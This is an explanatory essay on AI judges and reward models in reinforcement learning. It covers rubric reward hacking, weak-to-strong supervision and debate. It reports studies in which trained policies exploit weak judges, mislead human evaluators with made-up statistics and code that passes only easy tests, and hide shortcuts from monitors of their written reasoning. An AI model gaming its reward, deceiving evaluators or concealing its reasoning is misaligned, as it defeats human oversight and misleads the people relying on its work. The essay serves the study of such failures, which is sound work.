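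Getting a verdict from a small model can also take less computation than having it write one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a judge's internal activity to predict whether GPT-4o would say that an answer meets a criterion. Labels for 500 answers cost about $2.43. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of four sizes. Agreement is on a scale from 0 to 1.

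| Judge with a probe | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594, but took almost 11 times as much judging time as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high reward, so reward variance was low. The comparison includes only one policy per judge, and GPT-4o supplied both the probes' labels and the final scores. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the best policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but they did not compare policies trained with different judges in this way.

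Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how rubric judges fail over a longer run. They trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge equally easily, which fits Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

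The damage also showed on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and the policy had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the policy was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

Parameter count would not have been a reliable way to choose a judge here either. Before training, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and the 120-billion-parameter version on 92.1%, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed on only 61.9%.

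The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied. Neither could penalize flaws that the rubric didn't cover. Gupta and Joshi found that even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

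The judge's own scores can't be used to decide when to stop training, because they kept rising after quality had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap narrows while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. With the weaker judge, it stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs.

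## Judging answers the judge could not have produced

A judge that knows no medicine can check a dose against a rubric, but only if whoever wrote the rubric knew the right dose. As policies become more capable, judges will more often have to evaluate answers they could not have written, and sometimes nobody will know enough to write a rubric.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with a small model standing in for human supervisors. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting the human preferences used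 to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on the weak labels reaches 70%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

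On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only a little stronger than their supervisors, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. In reward modeling, students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

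Burns and colleagues suggest that students can beat their supervisors because a large model already has a good grasp of many tasks from its original training, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to copy its labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers raised the PGR on language tasks to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

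These results may be too optimistic about people supervising models more capable than themselves. GPT-4 was probably trained on many human answers to similar questions, which would make its ability easier to bring out. Future models will also be good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

### Why reward modeling recovered so little

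Burns and colleagues leave this question open, but some of their experiments offer hints. Before training the student on preferences, they trained it to predict the prompts and answers in the dataset, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the student had not been representing the relevant qualities clearly enough. Stopping training at the best moment also helped, because students with much weaker supervisors first improved and then began to learn their supervisors' errors. With both changes, the PGR reached 30–40%, although a developer with only weak labels couldn't find the best moment to stop, because that requires correct labels. The confidence term did not help here, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Weak to strong generalization*.

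Tao and Li argue that accuracy at predicting human preferences is a questionable way to evaluate alignment, because those preferences are noisy. When they instead scored the answers that policies wrote, policies trained on labels from their 125-million-parameter model did as well as those trained on human labels.

They have a point about accuracy, but random noise can't explain a low PGR. As in the PaLM 2 calculation, random errors in the test labels shrink every score's distance from 50% by the same factor. If the test labels in the example above were right only 80% of the time, scores of 60%, 70% and 80% would become 56%, 62% and 68%, and the PGR would still be 6/12, or 50%.

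Systematic noise in the human labels could lower the PGR. The copy trained on those labels may learn its annotators' quirks, such as a taste for a certain phrasing, and score higher on a test labeled by the same kind of annotators. That advantage would be mistaken for ability that the weakly supervised student lacks. Nobody has measured how much of the missing 90% this accounts for.

The two experiments also test different things. Tao and Li's labeler disagreed with people mostly on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm. Their reply is persuasive for everyday chat, but much less so for pairs in which one answer is right and the labeler can't tell which. Chess puzzles and most of the language tasks have definite answers, so noisy preferences can't be the reason students fell short of the ceiling on them.

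### Learning from a weak teacher without copying it

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has since inspired some theory. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves for regression that

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \;\le\; E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

where $E$ is the error of one set of predictions measured against another. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student ends up 3 away from the teacher's labels, the student's true error is at most 7. The student gains by failing to fit some of the teacher's mistakes.

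This is another reason systematic errors are worse than random ones. A student will have trouble fitting mistakes that follow no rule, but it can easily learn a rule like "the longer answer is better." It would then fit the labels closely, and the theorem would guarantee almost no gain. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues also found that students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

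Two papers add conditions. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that noise traps a student unless earlier training has given it a good starting point, in which case it can overcome even a systematic bias in the teacher's labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) warns that when reward models learn from weaker ones, their gains on familiar preferences may not carry over to different preferences.

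The result also depends on what the student learns from its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, lowered the student's score to about 50%.

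The researchers then rewarded the student for moving in the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved the teacher:

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher after reinforcement learning and $\pi_{T_0}$ is the same model before it. If that training made a step in a solution more likely, the student gets a positive reward for the step, even if the teacher still gives it a low probability. The student's score rose to 63.1%. A stronger student with 4 billion parameters improved from 72.5% to 77.6%.

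Tao and Li get labels from their small model with the same subtraction. The subtraction removes much of the small model's behavior from before the extra training, including many of its limitations. It also resembles the Tülu 3 experiment, in which a policy learned from the difference between two models weaker than itself.

However, the small teacher never had to judge the student's mathematics. During the teacher's own training, an automatic answer checker had identified which solutions were correct. The experiment shows that a small model can pass this information on to a stronger one, but not that it can work out for itself which of the stronger model's solutions are right.

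### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained policies against reward models, which Burns and colleagues did not do, and then asked people to check the policies' answers.

One task was to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program for a difficult coding problem. Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human ratings of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

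The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

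| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, they ended up less accurate than a coin flip. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its figures don't simply reflect a different mix of questions. Most evaluators became less accurate (71%, 76% and 90% in the three setups), and they spent about as much time on each answer as before.

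On the reading task, the trained policy supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. On the programming task, its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while those from the untrained policy typically failed the first one. One such program was harder to read than the untrained policy's attempt, so the evaluator had to rely on tests. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's attempt.

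The policy had never been trained on these evaluators' verdicts. It had learned to score well with two reward models and pass two simple tests, and the same tactics also persuaded people. This transfer is the most useful result for AI feedback, because a developer who checks an AI judge by reading a few dozen answers may fall for the same tricks as the judge.

The time limits on the human judges are less relevant to an AI judge, which can read 5,000 tokens in seconds and run hundreds of tests if given the means. But the debate experiment described earlier suggests that a tight limit on its reasoning may have a similar effect. One AI judge is also more uniform than 45 people, so a trick that works on it once will probably keep working.

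The study didn't compare more and less capable judges, so it doesn't show how much a better one would have helped. When the researchers trained policies directly on correctness, the policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

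A judge can go wrong even without facing a trained opponent. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can recognize a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. Another 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

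One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts. The company pays $3,000 on April 1, 2023, and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. Under the relevant rule, the company spreads the total evenly over the two years, so its expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A judge that doesn't know the rule might accept $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

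Five of the models then served as judges and tried to pick the correct answer from pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows how well four of them agreed with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no help | With expert's solution | Questions it had answered incorrectly: no help | With its own answer as reference | With expert's solution |
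| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

All four judges were much worse at judging answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them the expert's solution restored most of the agreement, so the main reason can't be that those questions were harder to judge in any case, though they presumably were. GPT-4o did even worse when asked to write its own solution first, because it then compared both answers with a wrong one.

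A larger judge helps here mainly when it can answer more of the questions itself, and larger models did not always do so. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied at 46.3%, although Llama has ten times as many parameters. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B could judge the same answers better than GPT-4o when only Qwen was given an expert's solution. This agrees with the earlier results on legal questions, where a reference answer made a small judge nearly as good as a large one.

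The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement across the five judges averaged 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the expert's solution and 0.21 with a version of that solution containing a deliberate error. Solutions that GPT-4o had written and people had checked led to agreement of 0.61, nearly as high as with the experts' solutions. Checking a model's solution may therefore be enough, and it usually takes less work than writing one. Skipping the check is risky, because 15 of the 40 solutions GPT-4 had supplied for the older benchmark had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

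This suggests that a developer labeling preference pairs should sort the prompts before choosing a labeler. If a prompt has a checkable answer, a small labeler given a verified solution is probably the better purchase. Prompts for which nobody has a solution remain a problem.

### Tests, debate and a little expert advice

Running a program can replace some of the understanding needed to judge it, but only for the cases the tests cover. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming policy learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. The full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, and training on all of them produced more genuine progress. A larger judge that only read the code might have caught some of the errors, but a small judge with more tests could have caught them too, with less compute.

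Debate is meant for questions where no such check exists. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw in a wrong argument is easier than hiding it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges.

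On reading questions where only the debaters could see the article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Giving the judge the article worked even better. When debaters and judge had the same information, as in mathematics, science and logic questions, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Debate evidently helped judges more by supplying missing facts than by making up for weak reasoning.

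Debate had a clearer advantage over listening to a single adviser. When one strong model chose an answer and argued for it, judges tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

Kenton and colleagues prompted their models to debate but did not train them to win. The later paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train with debate and reports that the policy exploited the judge less. But the judge may still be a weak point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, which separates what they learned from what they already knew. People without expertise in the subject corrected their mistakes, while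 the weaker AI judges did not. An AI judge's high accuracy after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the debate helped it.

Another option is to consult a capable judge only occasionally. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Each policy's judge was another copy of the same model. A much stronger Claude Opus model stood in for a human expert.

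The researchers measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from having the expert score every answer. With only the weak judge, the story writer achieved 8% of that gain and the research planner 39% before overoptimization set in. The researchers then had the expert critique some recent answers at intervals during training, and fine-tuned the weak judge on those critiques. With this method, the story writer achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The research planner achieved all of it with 10 times fewer.

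The judge stayed the same size throughout, so most of its weakness came from a lack of guidance on the answers it was judging. Judges that learned only from the expert's scores were easier to exploit than judges that also learned from its reasoning. However, the same expert model gave the guidance and did the evaluation, which would therefore miss any flaws in the expert's own judgment.

### What an answer shows and what it leaves out

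How much any of this helps depends on what the judge has to detect. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a date error in a billing program and reply in one short paragraph. The agent sends a patch with a polite explanation.

A small judge is often good enough to assess qualities on the surface of an answer, such as its politeness, length and format, or whether it plainly refuses a request. This fits the tests of reward models described earlier, in which accuracy on safety and staying on topic leveled off at a few billion parameters. Deciding whether a model should have refused can take knowledge, even though the refusal itself is easy to see, as it did when invented platform rules fooled several large judges.

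Whether the patch handles leap years is harder to judge. The code contains all the evidence, but the judge has to reason about it or run it. Factual claims, mathematical proofs and subtle bugs are similarly hard to check. A more capable judge helps most in these cases, but references, tests and expert critiques can substitute for one. A judge with neither the ability nor this help has to rely on cues such as confidence and fluency, so training will teach the policy to sound confident and fluent.

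The reply may also leave out facts the judge would need. For example, the agent may have found the hidden tests and written its patch to match them, or it may have been careful only because it suspected that someone was watching. If an agent with good motives and one with bad motives would send the same reply, a judge of any size that sees only the reply must give both the same score, so preference training on those replies can't favor the better motive.

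Asking the model to write out its reasoning can reveal some of this, and many recent models write theirs out before answering. But the reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

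*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what that means, imagine 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the total grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone tracking the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. (The calculation is rough, because the 26% refers to suspicious features of the solutions and not to a count of shortcuts.)

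In a comparable run where the training signal could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the other run, though comparing two runs can't rule out other differences between them. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A more capable judge would not have solved this and might have made it worse. It could have recognized and penalized vaguer admissions too, so the model's safest choice would have been to say nothing. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. For the billing patch, the equivalent would be a log of the files the agent opened, which would show whether it had read the hidden tests. A small judge or a simple search could check that log.
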